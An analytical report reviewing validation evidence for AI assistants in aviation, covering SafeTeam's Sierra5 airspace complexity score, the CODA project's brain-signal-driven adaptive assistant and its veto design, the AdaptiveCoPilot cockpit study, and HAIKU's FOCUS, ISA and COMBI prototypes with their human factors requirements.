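For the first validation exercise, SafeTeam recruited eight controllers, including two supervisors and two instructors, working in countries from Spain to Singapore. They watched 21 recordings from three sectors of Austrian airspace above about 33,500 feet. Each recording showed 15 minutes of traffic at three times normal speed. The controllers imagined controlling the central sector and rated its complexity from 1 to 5. They did this online, on their own computers, tablets or phones, with no researcher present.

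The average correlation between a controller's ratings and the Sierra5 scores was 0.90, and it was similar in all three sectors (0.89 to 0.94). SafeTeam concludes that the score fits controllers' perceptions well, but wants to repeat the exercise with more people and include factors such as weather.

The high correlation shows that these controllers ranked the recordings in much the same order as Sierra5. But the exercise had no comparison condition, so we can't tell from it whether Sierra5 is better than a simple count of flights. SafeTeam's statistical test only rules out a correlation of zero, and flight counts might well have correlated with the ratings strongly enough to pass it too. The researchers could still check this by correlating the same ratings with the flight counts.

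The exercise also provides little evidence about workload. SafeTeam acknowledges that it could not reproduce the realistic control task needed to assess workload accurately. Nobody gave instructions, answered pilots or dealt with the results of an earlier decision. Two controllers could agree that a recording looks complex but differ greatly in how hard they would find the traffic to manage. To test the score against workload, researchers would need to measure both workload and performance while controllers manage the traffic in a simulator.

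Controllers' opinions also varied a lot. In the earlier poll, a controller from Singapore gave an average rating of 8.3 and one from the United Arab Emirates gave 5.3, although both had 14 years' experience. For Sector B, the ratings ranged from 1 to 7. An average of such ratings may not suit the controllers who work a given sector.

### Supervisors choosing between sector layouts

The second exercise tested whether the score affects decisions. Six supervisors from Hungary, Spain and Italy saw a simplified airspace with six small sectors and picked the best of three ways to divide the sectors between two controllers. The traffic came from Austrian records.

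Each supervisor completed 30 trials. In every trial they first chose a layout using only the flight counts (the control condition), then chose again with the Sierra5 scores added. In half the trials the second display also explained the score by showing its inputs and how they would change over the hour. The supervisors had up to 45 seconds to study each display.

Participants changed several of their choices after seeing the scores, equally often with and without the explanation. Their choices were more accurate with the explanation. They also trusted the score more with it, but their confidence in their own answers stayed the same. At the end, they rated the display with the explanation as very useful, about 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave the explanation its lowest rating on whether it showed how accurate the score is.

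SafeTeam concludes that supervisors use the score to divide airspace optimally and that explanations help them do it. But SafeTeam defined the best layout using Sierra5's own score and inputs, so "more accurate" means closer to Sierra5's answer. A supervisor who correctly rejected a bad score would have counted as wrong. The supervisors also always saw the counts alone first, so some of the changes may have come from a second look.

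One result suggests that supervisors may rely on the score too much. In some trials, two layouts had nearly equal scores, but the trend over the hour favoured the one with the slightly worse score. Supervisors did worse in these trials, apparently because they followed the score and ignored the trend on the same screen. This finding is tentative because only six people took part. The exercise included no deliberately wrong scores, so it could not test whether explanations help supervisors notice an error.

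### If staffing depends on a wrong score

A supervisor might merge two sectors with low scores and send the freed controllers elsewhere. If the scores understate the complexity of the traffic, the two remaining controllers may be overloaded within minutes. To split the sector again, the supervisor has to find two more controllers, who must check their equipment, inform neighbouring sectors and take over the traffic while it is at its most difficult.

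Scores that are too high use more controllers than needed and may cause needless flight delays. In the poll, Sierra5's scores were higher than the controllers' in 17 of the 19 scenarios, in some cases by more than two points. This makes little difference when a supervisor compares two layouts whose scores are equally inflated, but it is a serious problem if a fixed score triggers a split.

Errors could also build up over months. SafeTeam proposes using past scores as a guide to sector capacity and as training data for software that optimises sector layouts. A centre that planned its rosters from these scores might have no spare controllers when a score was wrong. In *Automate to illuminate*, an article from the air navigation trade body CANSO, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austro Control says the Austrian provider already calculates performance and fatigue-risk indices from live data to help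 with staffing and sector management.

In 2023 SafeTeam rated over-reliance on the assistant as a low risk because supervisors also use other tools. The UK Civil Aviation Authority was more concerned. Its review, in SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), found that there was no way to detect when forecasts were becoming less reliable and that the assistant did not display uncertainty. Nor did the assistant allow for regional differences in procedures or for controllers' experience.

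Showing the inputs, as Sierra5 does, protects against only some errors. If receivers lost the signals from a third of the aircraft, the flight count and the number of conflicts would both fall. The explanation would then agree with the wrong score, and the sector would look quiet. To notice a problem like this, the supervisor would need information that Sierra5's display does not currently include:

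- Eurocontrol's flight count next to Sierra5's own, with a warning if they differ or if flight plans are missing.
- A range for each score, probably wider for the last 20 minutes of the hour than for the first.
- The previous hour's forecast compared with the traffic and conflicts that actually occurred.
- Workload reports from the controllers in each sector, which could reveal problems the formula leaves out, such as storms or a crowded radio frequency.

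It is also unclear who would be responsible if a wrong score contributed to an incident. According to the UK regulator's review for SafeTeam, liability currently falls on the controller who makes decisions about conflicts. If a supervisor merged sectors because of Sierra5, the controller working the merged sector would probably never have seen the score.

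## An assistant that monitors the controller and takes over tasks

Sierra5 forecasts traffic but does not consider how the controller is coping with it. CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), a European project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, added the controller's state to the forecast. Its assistant estimates workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance from body signals, predicts the demands of the next few minutes, and offers to pass some flights to an AI before the controller is overloaded. Four controllers tried it in Madrid in March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025), a presentation of the final results, reports better situation awareness and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Workload did not change significantly, although workload peaks were the project's main example of what it wanted to prevent.

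SESAR JU, the European partnership that funded CODA, originally described a broader system that could also switch on other AI tools or request a sector split. The prototype only divided flights between the controller and the AI.

### From brain signals to an offer

CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) sets out the equipment for the trial. The controller wears an EEG headset with eight electrodes and a separate sensor for pulse and skin conductance. Software adjusts the signals for each controller using recordings from an exercise in November 2024. Every minute, the software rates the controller's workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high.

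A separate program uses the list of flights to forecast the same four states about five minutes ahead. Another uses flight plans and the tasks already done to estimate how likely the controller is to perform each task for each flight in the next five minutes. The simulator became unstable when the researchers extracted live data from it, so someone had to enter the controller's actions on a tablet.

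CODA uses "a simple algorithm" to combine these readings. When the algorithm indicates that the controller needs help, the assistant offers to pass whole flights to the AI, between five and two minutes before they enter the sector. The controller can accept or ignore the offer. If the controller accepts, the list of flights changes and the software recalculates the forecast. The prototype also had a setting that assigned selected flights to the AI automatically, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked the AI's flights on the screen.

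The AI did not exist. CODA was meant to activate tools from other companies or projects, and developing them was outside its scope. The trial plan has a second air traffic controller play the AI at another console, a technique called Wizard of Oz. This is a sensible way to study how controllers react to an assistant before anyone builds it, but it complicates the safety results.

### The rule for stepping in

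*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design from the same project, in which the controller can veto what the assistant does. The assistant has three modes. In Manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it notifies the controller and takes over the task unless the controller objects within a few seconds.

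The assistant chooses a mode from three indices: traffic, pending tasks, and the controller's need for support as estimated from body signals. Each index has a current and a predicted level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The assistant combines the two levels into a score:

score = a × current level + b × predicted level, where a + b = 1

The highest of the three scores counts as the overall need for support. If it stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. The assistant moves down a mode when the score stays at or below a lower threshold for long enough, or when the estimate of the controller's state is missing or too uncertain. The waiting times and the gap between the two thresholds keep the assistant from switching back and forth when the score hovers near a threshold.

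Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the weights or thresholds. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the assistant moves up to Proactive-Light at 2 and to Proactive-Strong at 2.5. Traffic is medium now and high in the forecast, so it scores 2.5. Pending tasks are medium in both, so they score 2, and the controller is calm, which scores 1. The highest score is 2.5, so the assistant starts taking over tasks from a controller who is coping well. The formula requires a confident estimate of the controller's state for this step, but the estimate need not show strain. In the paper's example, the controller is strained when the assistant moves to Proactive-Strong, so the formula and the example do not quite match.

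Three indices with three levels each, both now and in the forecast, make 3⁶ = 729 possible situations. To make the policy easier to check, the designers expressed it as a decision tree at most four levels deep, which a controller or safety analyst can read as a handful of if-then rules. They also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation. These judgements are opinions and do not show that the behaviour is safe.

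The design limits the assistant to routine tasks, such as preparing a change of transponder code. The controller keeps all tasks that affect separation, and the assistant may not take over any task for a flight in a suspected conflict. The trial went further by giving the assistant control of whole flights, which includes keeping them away from other aircraft. Bonelli's example of a suitable flight is one that crosses the sector without interacting with other traffic, but a flight can lose that status as soon as another pilot asks for a new route.

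Swedish controllers raised this problem with a different assistant. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), two controllers tried two prototypes while others watched and commented. The group accepted an assistant that coordinated a route near the sector border. They objected to one that took charge of a flight and resolved its conflicts, because other aircraft could change their routes at any time and the group didn't know how the assistant would react.

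### The Human Machine Performance Envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. The Human Machine Performance Envelope applies this idea to a human-machine team. A team may cope with high workload or with poor awareness but fail when both occur at once. Ideally, the envelope would show how close the team is to failure.

CODA's version has three components:

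| Component | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's mental state | Workload, vigilance, fatigue, stress | Body signals |
| Interaction with the AI | Trust, acceptance, clarity of explanations, situation awareness | Questionnaires |
| Results | Trajectories, safety, number of instructions | Simulator logs |

Bonelli shows the three added together to form an index, but gives no weights, scale or threshold for identifying when a team is about to fail.

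In a hypothetical example, traffic builds up over half an hour, and researchers score the team from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Spare capacity is the opposite of workload.

| Time | Spare capacity | Awareness | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 60 | 85 | 100 | 82 |
| 10:15 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 10:30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 57 |

By 10:30 no aircraft have come too close together, so the results still look perfect. But the controller is now very busy and has lost track of much of the traffic. If a pilot climbs to the wrong height, the controller may notice too late to do much about it, or not at all. An envelope could set a combined limit on awareness and spare capacity, for example by requiring awareness of at least 60 whenever spare capacity is below 30. The team would cross this limit between 10:15 and 10:30, before anything had gone wrong.

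A simple average is less useful because it can give the same score to controllers who need different help. The controller in the table scores 57 and probably needs fewer flights. A controller with a spare capacity of 50, an awareness of 20 and perfect results also scores 57, but this controller has time and has lost track of the traffic. Passing more flights to the AI could reduce their awareness further.

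CODA would not have detected the whole problem at 10:30, because it measured workload continuously but awareness only with questionnaires. Bonelli suggests using the envelope to adjust automation in real time, which would require either a real-time measure of awareness or evidence that awareness can be inferred from the body signals.

### The trial in Madrid

The four controllers were recruited through the international federation of controllers' associations. They worked in a Eurocontrol simulator from 17 to 21 March 2025, speaking by radio with people who played the pilots. In one of the three scenarios, traffic increased gradually, so the researchers could see whether CODA helped as workload built up. In another, traffic decreased, to show how controllers recovered after a busy period. The third had two sharp peaks with medium traffic in between.

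| Area | Result reported by Bonelli |
|---|---|
| Safety | Maintained in normal traffic; fewer conflicts at peaks |
| Efficiency | Slightly better operations; no measurable cost saving |
| Capacity | No measurable change in the number of flights handled |
| Workload | No significant change |
| Other states | Better vigilance and situation awareness; less stress and fatigue |
| Acceptance | Allocation seemed logical and efficient; roles relatively clear; interface needs work |

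The presentation gives no conflict counts or effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much safer the peaks were. If a second controller played the AI, as planned, the improvement could simply be due to two qualified people sharing the traffic. They should have had fewer conflicts than one controller alone, even if CODA had offered the flights at the wrong moments. The result is therefore weak evidence about CODA's timing and doesn't show how safely real software would handle the flights.

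Bonelli says workload did not change partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the AI's flights. Monitoring is the more serious problem because it may not go away with practice, and a controller who hands a flight to the AI but keeps watching it has only replaced one task with another. A notice from CODA about the final validation results mentions an improvement in workload, but Bonelli's presentation does not support this. With four controllers, the trial was also too small to rule out an effect. The average change would have to be about twice the standard deviation of the controllers' individual changes for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

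Bonelli still expects CODA to increase capacity. The trial could hardly have tested this, since the researchers set the amount of traffic in advance. To test it, they would have to raise the traffic, with and without the assistant, until controllers could no longer handle it safely.

According to Bonelli, the results show that three factors influence how well people and AI work together: accurate trust calibration, behaviour that fits the context, and efficient explanation. Behaviour that fits the context includes not offering to take a flight while the controller is negotiating with the next sector. Efficient explanation means quickly telling controllers why the assistant is acting. All three factors are plausible, and controllers asked for similar things in the design workshops. But Bonelli describes no comparison in which the researchers varied the explanations or the controllers' trust,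 so the trial does not show how much any of these factors matters.

### Does the envelope measure collaboration?

Bonelli concludes that the envelope "proved to be a strong indicator of controller-AI collaboration". To check this, researchers need to compare the envelope with an independent measure of collaboration. The presentation does not name one.

Trust, situation awareness and safety could not serve as independent outcomes, because they are already part of the envelope. An index tends to correlate with its own components. For example, the sum of three unrelated components with equal variance correlates at about 0.58 with each of them. With only four controllers and one score for each, even a correlation with an independent outcome would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

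Researchers could compare the index with better outcomes. Experienced instructors could watch recordings and rate the teamwork without seeing the index. Researchers could also have the AI make a mistake and time how long the controller takes to notice. To test the envelope as a warning, they could calculate it at one moment and check whether it predicts a loss of separation or a missed call in the next five minutes. It should predict these better than the number of flights in the sector does, because researchers can count flights without having the controller wear a headset.

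For now, the envelope is best seen as a list of things to measure. It combines different kinds of evidence, as SafeTeam recommends, and might have shown that stress fell while workload did not. Keeping the three components separate would preserve that information.

### What a random condition rules out

A cockpit study, *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested the value of adapting to the operator more directly. Its assistant guides pilots through the preflight checklist of a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality. A headband measures changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software uses these to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model then selects how much detail to include in the next instruction and whether to give it as text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing at the right control.

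Eight pilots completed the checklist under three conditions, although technical faults made some of the brain data from two pilots unusable. In the baseline condition, they had a paper checklist and an alert when they made an error. In the random and adaptive conditions, they also received guidance after a 10-second delay. The software chose the form of the guidance at random in the random condition, and the language model chose it in the adaptive condition.

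The random condition is needed because any improvement over the paper checklist could come from having more help or from the novelty of the pointing hand. Both explanations apply equally to random guidance, so if adaptive guidance does better than random guidance, how the assistant chooses its guidance must matter.

| Measure | Adaptive compared with baseline | Adaptive compared with random |
|---|---|---|
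| Odds of optimal working memory | About 2 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| Odds of optimal perception | About 4 times higher | About a third lower |
| Optimal attention | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The perception result shows why the random condition was worth including. Adaptive guidance did much better than the paper checklist, but random guidance did even better, so the benefit came from the guidance rather than from adapting it. Only working memory improved because the guidance was adaptive. Even this result is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the classifier produced ten readings a second, each based on the previous ten seconds, and neighbouring readings therefore used nearly the same data.

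The random condition also cannot show that the brain signals were responsible, because the language model rewrote the instructions using the pilot's current task and gaze direction as well. Researchers could isolate the signals' effect by giving the model another pilot's brain readings and keeping everything else the same.

More worryingly, although the pilots liked the adaptive guidance and had more "optimal" working memory readings with it, they made more mistakes than with the paper checklist. Wen and colleagues suspect complacency. They write in the abstract that the assistant shortened completion times, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.30 and p = 0.40). Better brain readings are therefore not enough to show that an assistant helps, and the same caution applies to the lower stress and fatigue in CODA's trial.

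CODA needs a similar control for another reason. Most workload peaks soon pass anyway, so an assistant that steps in at a peak will often seem to help. To test whether the assistant's offers make a difference, researchers could withhold them at a random half of the moments when the rule calls for one, then compare what happens with and without an offer.

### Misread signals

Members of the CODA project do not fully agree on how far to trust the sensors. Bonelli reports that EEG reliably assessed all four mental states in real time. The forecasts were weaker. They were reasonable for workload and fatigue but less accurate and more static for stress and vigilance. Veyrié and colleagues caution that many other influences affect such signals, that studies disagree about some of the effects, and that using the signals to predict a person's state reliably will require more research.

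The design deals with this by attaching a confidence level to each estimate. When confidence is too low, the assistant relies on traffic and pending tasks and cannot enter Proactive-Strong. This protects against a loose electrode but not against a wrong estimate with a high confidence level. A sensor fault may also reduce the assistant's help during a traffic peak. One published rule moves the assistant from Proactive-Light back to Manual when the estimate is lost, although another allows it to enter Proactive-Light based on traffic alone.

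The assistant can also read the controller's state correctly and respond in the wrong way. A controller's vigilance may be low because there is too little to do, and the assistant would then worsen the out-of-the-loop problem by taking over more tasks. Veyrié and colleagues combine fatigue, stress, workload and vigilance into a single need for support, but don't explain how the assistant would tell a bored controller from an overloaded one. AdaptiveCoPilot does treat the two cases differently, giving underloaded pilots more information and overloaded pilots less.

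An assistant might do better with more signals. DIALOG, another European project, is developing one that follows controllers' gaze and tries to infer their intentions. The target, according to SESAR JU, is for it to recognise 80% of controllers' requests. The project runs until February 2027.

### Surprises and the five-second veto

An assistant that reallocates work by itself can leave a controller unsure who is responsible for a flight. A fixed division of flights avoids this but cannot respond to a sudden peak. CODA reallocates tasks automatically and shows the controller each change. Its screen has one column for the controller's tasks and another for the assistant's, and a task moves to the other column when it is reassigned. A short message gives the reason, such as high predicted traffic.

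The designers developed the screen in three workshops with eight experienced controllers, all of them instructors at a French aviation university. In the last workshop, two of them reviewed a version that allowed five seconds for a veto. They thought this was much too short and that 10 or 15 seconds would be better. Evidence from Sweden supports their view. According to Lundberg and colleagues, a controller needs about 10 seconds to check a single direct route for conflicts.

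Giving the controller more time to veto only partly solves the problem. Proactive-Strong is meant for times of high demand, when the controller is least likely to read a message and object to it. A controller who doesn't respond may agree, or may be talking to a pilot. The Swedish prototypes had the same weakness, since they took a default action if the controller did not respond. Proactive-Light is safer in this respect because nothing changes without an answer, but it gives the controller another decision to make at a busy time.

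Controllers also wanted to be able to take a task back after the veto period. Veyrié and colleagues allow this until the assistant starts the task. After that, the controller can resume responsibility but has to correct any mistake through normal procedures. The screen shows who owns the task, but the controller still has to work out what the assistant has done and how the situation has changed.

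Timing also matters before the handover. The controllers wanted to see changes coming five or six minutes ahead, because they plan that far ahead, and one commented that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". In the trial, CODA's offers could come as late as two minutes before a flight entered the sector.

### Who sees the controller's mental state?

A headset that detects fatigue also records when an employee was tired, stressed or inattentive. Controllers in the workshops asked how the system infers these states and how much of this it should display. They preferred a simple warning such as "FATIGUE", with details available on request, partly because constant feedback about their mental state would distract them. The designers made this a requirement.

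This settles what is shown to controllers but not to their employers. The workshops also produced a proposal to alert the supervisor when a controller is overloaded or fatigued, which could improve safety because the supervisor can split the sector or arrange a break. Veyrié and colleagues stress that their index measures the need for support, not fitness for duty. But that distinction becomes hard to maintain once the index reaches a supervisor who decides who keeps working.

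The assistant's log raises a similar problem. For each change of mode, the log can record which index crossed which threshold, so investigators can reconstruct why the assistant acted. The same entries could show that a particular controller was strained shortly before an incident. Controllers who fear this may refuse the headset or worry about their readings while they work.

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An air traffic organisation could argue that estimating stress to prevent an overload falls under the safety exception, but that argument would not cover using the same data in a performance review. Veyrié and colleagues do not specify who may read the log or how long the organisation may keep it. An organisation could reduce the risk by storing only the changes of mode and deleting the brain and heart signals at the end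 of each shift, but investigators could not then check whether the assistant had misread those signals.

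## Human factors checks across the HAIKU prototypes

SafeTeam and CODA each chose measures to suit their own assistants. HAIKU, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, built six prototypes for very different jobs and tried to check them all with one long list of human factors questions. The reviews led to sensible design changes, but HAIKU's papers do not show that an assistant that does well on these questions is safer to work with.

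CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* describes the six uses:

- FOCUS helps an airline pilot flying alone to recover from a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike.
- COMBI suggests new routes or airports when bad weather or a closure disrupts a flight.
- ISA (Intelligent Sequence Assistant) works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway and shows it to the tower controller.
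- An assistant for urban air mobility would manage drones and air taxis with very little human involvement, and is still an early concept.
- An assistant developed with London Luton Airport analyses data to improve airport safety, and is the closest of the six to operational use.
- Another airport assistant, which includes a chatbot for passengers, monitors conditions that help infectious diseases spread indoors.

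The project planned two rounds of trials and wrote a validation framework with success criteria, measures and protocols for both. According to CORDIS, all six prototypes had been through the first round by February 2024.

### The list of requirements

Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol set out the current list of 165 requirements in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025). The requirements are worded as questions and grouped into eight areas. They draw on earlier human factors research, an existing assessment process for European air traffic management, and EASA's guidance. The list shares 51 requirements with that guidance, and many of the others cover matters it largely leaves out, such as staffing and wellbeing.

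| Area | Questions | Example of what the team considers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether licensed pilots or controllers take part in the design |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether the operator can reject a task |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether the operator can see which data the assistant ignored |
| Communication | 21 | Whether operators know which body signals the assistant records |
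| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people are present to recover if the assistant fails |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Whether the operator has displays that do not depend on the assistant |
| Competencies and training | 18 | What new training operators need |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | How the assistant affects staffing and wellbeing |

The published counts add up to 167, two more than the stated total. Sense-making is the largest area because it covers both what is happening and why the assistant recommends a particular response.

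Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe how a team uses the list, which then had 160 questions in nine areas. A human factors specialist leads the review, joined by the design owner, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the prototype. They answer each question with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and write a short justification. If a requirement applies and the prototype does not meet it, the designers have to change something. The team also draws a diagram of what the operator and the assistant each do from moment to moment, which can reveal points where the two are not coordinated. It carries out a separate hazard analysis as well.

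Some justifications describe the design, some report what happened in a simulator, and others give participants' opinions. Kirwan wants answers that evidence can justify but does not specify how much evidence a "yes" requires. For the three prototypes with the most teamwork (FOCUS, COMBI and ISA), a review typically took a full day, or about three minutes per question over eight hours. That gives the team time to discuss existing evidence but not to collect more.

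Many questions about training and organisation do not apply until a prototype is nearly ready for service. The answers also depend on how much authority the assistant has. Kirwan expects assistants below EASA's Level 2B to need only simple communication, although they may have to explain complex advice. Level 2B requires much fuller communication.

| | FOCUS | COMBI | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA level, according to Kirwan | Not stated | 2A/2B | 2A |
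| Can the operator change its priorities to explore alternatives? | No | Yes | No |
| How does it explain its output? | Summary on a side screen | Reasons for each suggested airport, on request | Usually one line |

The time available seems to matter at least as much as the EASA level when designing explanations. A crew choosing another airport in cruise has time to compare reasons, but a pilot recovering from a lightning strike does not. Pilots had little time for FOCUS's explanations in either of its trials. A designer who looked only at the EASA level could give the operator a complete explanation that they have no time to use.

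### FOCUS and the startled pilot

Startle is a rapid protective reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, and can occur without startle. Both can disrupt a pilot's thinking, and a pilot flying alone has no colleague to take over. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) designed the assistant in *FOCUS* for this situation.

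FOCUS is meant to calm the pilot with light and touch. A green glow around the screens and in the cockpit follows a ten-second cycle, brightening when the pilot should breathe in and dimming when they should breathe out. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat.

It also directs the pilot's attention. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and the software keeps a score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot is not looking at the parameter, at a rate that depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. Below one threshold, a "caution" box appears around the parameter. If the score keeps falling, the box changes to a "warning". A glance at the instrument should remove the box.

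Five airline pilots tried FOCUS alone in an Airbus A320 simulator after about 20 minutes of training. All five flew a final approach on which lightning struck with a bang and a flash, and the automation disconnected. Three also flew a take-off after which loose cargo shifted and pitched the nose up. The researchers recorded heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and facial expressions. The pilots also answered questionnaires and gave interviews.

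| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Lightning strike (5 pilots) | Cargo shift (3 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Startle | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Surprise | 7.6 | 5.0 |

The lightning strike worked as a test of startle, which is hard to produce in a simulator. The pilots rated the attention guidance 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness. One missed a speed change until FOCUS highlighted it. Another was already planning to check the highlighted instruments but said the boxes saved time.

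The calming functions did less well. Some pilots found it hard to focus on their breathing while dealing with failed automation, and one noticed the light only during its last cycle. Nobody noticed the wristband during the scenarios. It could still have worked, but the trial could not show this because the pilots did not fly the same scenarios without it. *Airline pilots' perceived operational benefit of a startle and surprise management method* reports similar difficulties from interviews with ten other airline pilots. They had learned a technique for managing startle and found it useful, but they felt an urge to act instead of using it and considered their physical symptoms less important than situation awareness.

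FOCUS also distracted pilots. The eye tracker repeatedly failed to register glances at the heading and at the aircraft's deviation from the runway centreline, so red boxes stayed around instruments the pilot had already checked. As more boxes appeared, pilots became unsure where to look first, which is a serious fault in an assistant meant for people who are briefly unable to think clearly.

The trial had no control condition, so it cannot show whether FOCUS shortens recovery. The pilots were unsure whether FOCUS limits the effects of startle. Kirwan writes that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly in two simulations. But the paper gives no recovery times, and the changes tested in the second simulation, with 12 pilots, were still being analysed when it was written.

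It is also unclear whether FOCUS can tell when a pilot is startled. Kirwan describes a trained model that detects startle from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. But in the five-pilot trial the experimenters did the detecting themselves, and a later review by Causse and colleagues, who include three of FOCUS's developers, still lists automatic detection as future work. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, note that startle and surprise are often hard to tell apart in practice. A false detection would fill a busy cockpit with pulsing light, and a pilot whose startle went undetected would get no help unless they switched FOCUS on by hand.

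Even with perfect detection, FOCUS would address only part of the problem. Its boxes help pilots perceive information, but the crew of Air France 447 mainly failed to understand their situation. A box around the altitude might have helped them see that they were descending, but it would not have told them why.

The requirements review improved the FOCUS prototype. One question was "Is the interaction medium appropriate for the task", with examples such as touchscreen and voice. Pilots in the first trial had found the red too strong and suggested adding speech, so the team added spoken prompts such as "vertical speed!" and tested the changes in the second trial. The review raised 27 issues, including whether FOCUS might interfere with other alerts in an emergency, a risk the spoken prompts could increase.

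### ISA and the order of the runway

At an airport with one runway, the tower controller fits departures into the gaps between arrivals. For example, a Ryanair flight may be due to land, followed by a KLM take-off and then a British Airways landing. If the British Airways flight approaches faster than expected, the gap for the take-off may become too short. The digital assistant ISA recalculates the order, moves the British Airways flight ahead of the KLM flight on the controller's electronic flight strips, and explains why. Its neural network uses data from tens of thousands of landings at Alicante in Spain.

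Controllers tried ISA in a tower simulator in Madrid run by Skyway, a Spanish air traffic control company. Kirwan and colleagues published ten of the review team's answers about the interface after the first trial. Six were "yes", three were a mixture of yes and no, and one was "not applicable".

Some of the answers are more favourable than the evidence behind them. One requirement is that the operator can tell "when the alerting situation raised by the AI is resolved". The team answered yes because arrows on the strips mark a change of order, but added that some participants had missed the arrows and that they might need to be more visible. It also answered yes when assessing whether the screen shows all the required information clearly, although some of the explanations had confused users. The only justification given for the answer on whether alerts attract attention is that the alert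 is "pretty clear".

The comments are more useful than the yes-or-no answers because they show the designers what to fix. The separate hazard analysis led to another change, a short briefing on ISA for the controller who takes over a shift. Neither Kirwan and colleagues nor Kirwan's 2025 paper gives the number of controllers in the trial, their workload, or how well they used the runway with and without ISA. Better use of the runway and fewer go-arounds are therefore expected benefits that have not been measured.

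ISA's authority also needs closer examination than it gets in the published answers. Kirwan says the controller remains in charge, but if the controller does nothing for a short time, ISA puts the new order into effect. As with CODA's strongest mode, a controller who doesn't respond may not have agreed. Controllers said they would probably use ISA when workload was high, which is when they are most likely to miss a change. They also wanted to use it only part of the time to keep up their own skills, but if they switch it on only at busy moments, they will have little practice in spotting its mistakes.

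### COMBI at three levels of assistance

Finding another airport during a flight can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, because they have to weigh fuel, runway length, weather and passengers' onward connections. COMBI takes less than a minute to identify up to three airports, according to Kirwan. The shorter time covers only the software's calculation, not the time the crew still needs to check the suggestions and decide.

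dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, treat the pilot and COMBI as one system so that they can compare different ways of sharing the work. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, made such a comparison with six airline pilots, who had about 9,000 flight hours each on average. The pilots worked through mock-ups of a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather, thinking aloud as they went. They told COMBI whether to put passenger comfort, airline profit or their own mental effort first. Safety was not negotiable.

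| Version | What COMBI offered |
|---|---|
| Level 1B, decision support | Three routes |
| Level 2A, cooperation | One route for minor threats, otherwise the same as 1B |
| Level 2B, collaboration | Two routes with different compromises between the pilot's priorities |

Pilots rated the 1B version most useful overall, followed by 2B and then 2A, although the researchers had expected each level to improve decisions compared with the one below it. All three scored above 5 out of 10. Average trust was 2.75 out of 5 and hardly changed after the pilots used the mock-ups. Pilots decided fastest with 2A, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that the pilots sometimes accepted its single route because it was good enough.

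These results provide little evidence about EASA's levels, because the number of routes changed along with the level. Pilots' preference fell with the number of routes, from three to two to one. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to offer the same number of routes at every level and change only how the pilot and COMBI arrive at them. The mock-ups also could not show how pilots would choose under the pressure of a real flight. Another 12 pilots later took part in simulations, for which Kirwan gives no figures.

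### How assistants could affect safety culture

An assistant can also change how people behave when they are not using it. Safety culture is an organisation's shared attitudes and habits about safety, such as whether staff report mistakes and challenge unsafe behaviour. Air traffic organisations in more than thirty European countries have surveyed theirs with a Eurocontrol questionnaire, which now has 50 items. In *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture* (2023), Kirwan considered how an assistant might change the answers to each item.

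This produced 18 concerns and a similar number of benefits, which Kirwan combined into six of each. The concerns are:

- Staff and managers may feel less responsible for safety if the assistant appears to take care of it.
- The public may not accept aircraft flown by AI, and one major crash could delay their introduction for years.
- After an accident, a court could blame operators for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice.
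- Operators may resent an assistant that corrects them, especially if it reports their performance to management.
- The assistant's owner could give safety less weight against cost or emissions without operators being able to tell.
- Smaller teams and less challenging work could reduce people's motivation and commitment to safety.

The possible benefits are:

- An assistant connected to all the sensors might diagnose an emergency in seconds.
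- Its records could help investigators understand why a crew made a decision.
- It could find warning signs in operational data before they develop into accidents.
- It could give staff up-to-date information about procedures, weather and hazards.
- It could make sure that junior members of a team get a hearing.
- It could show where written procedures differ from everyday practice, and which of the two is safer.

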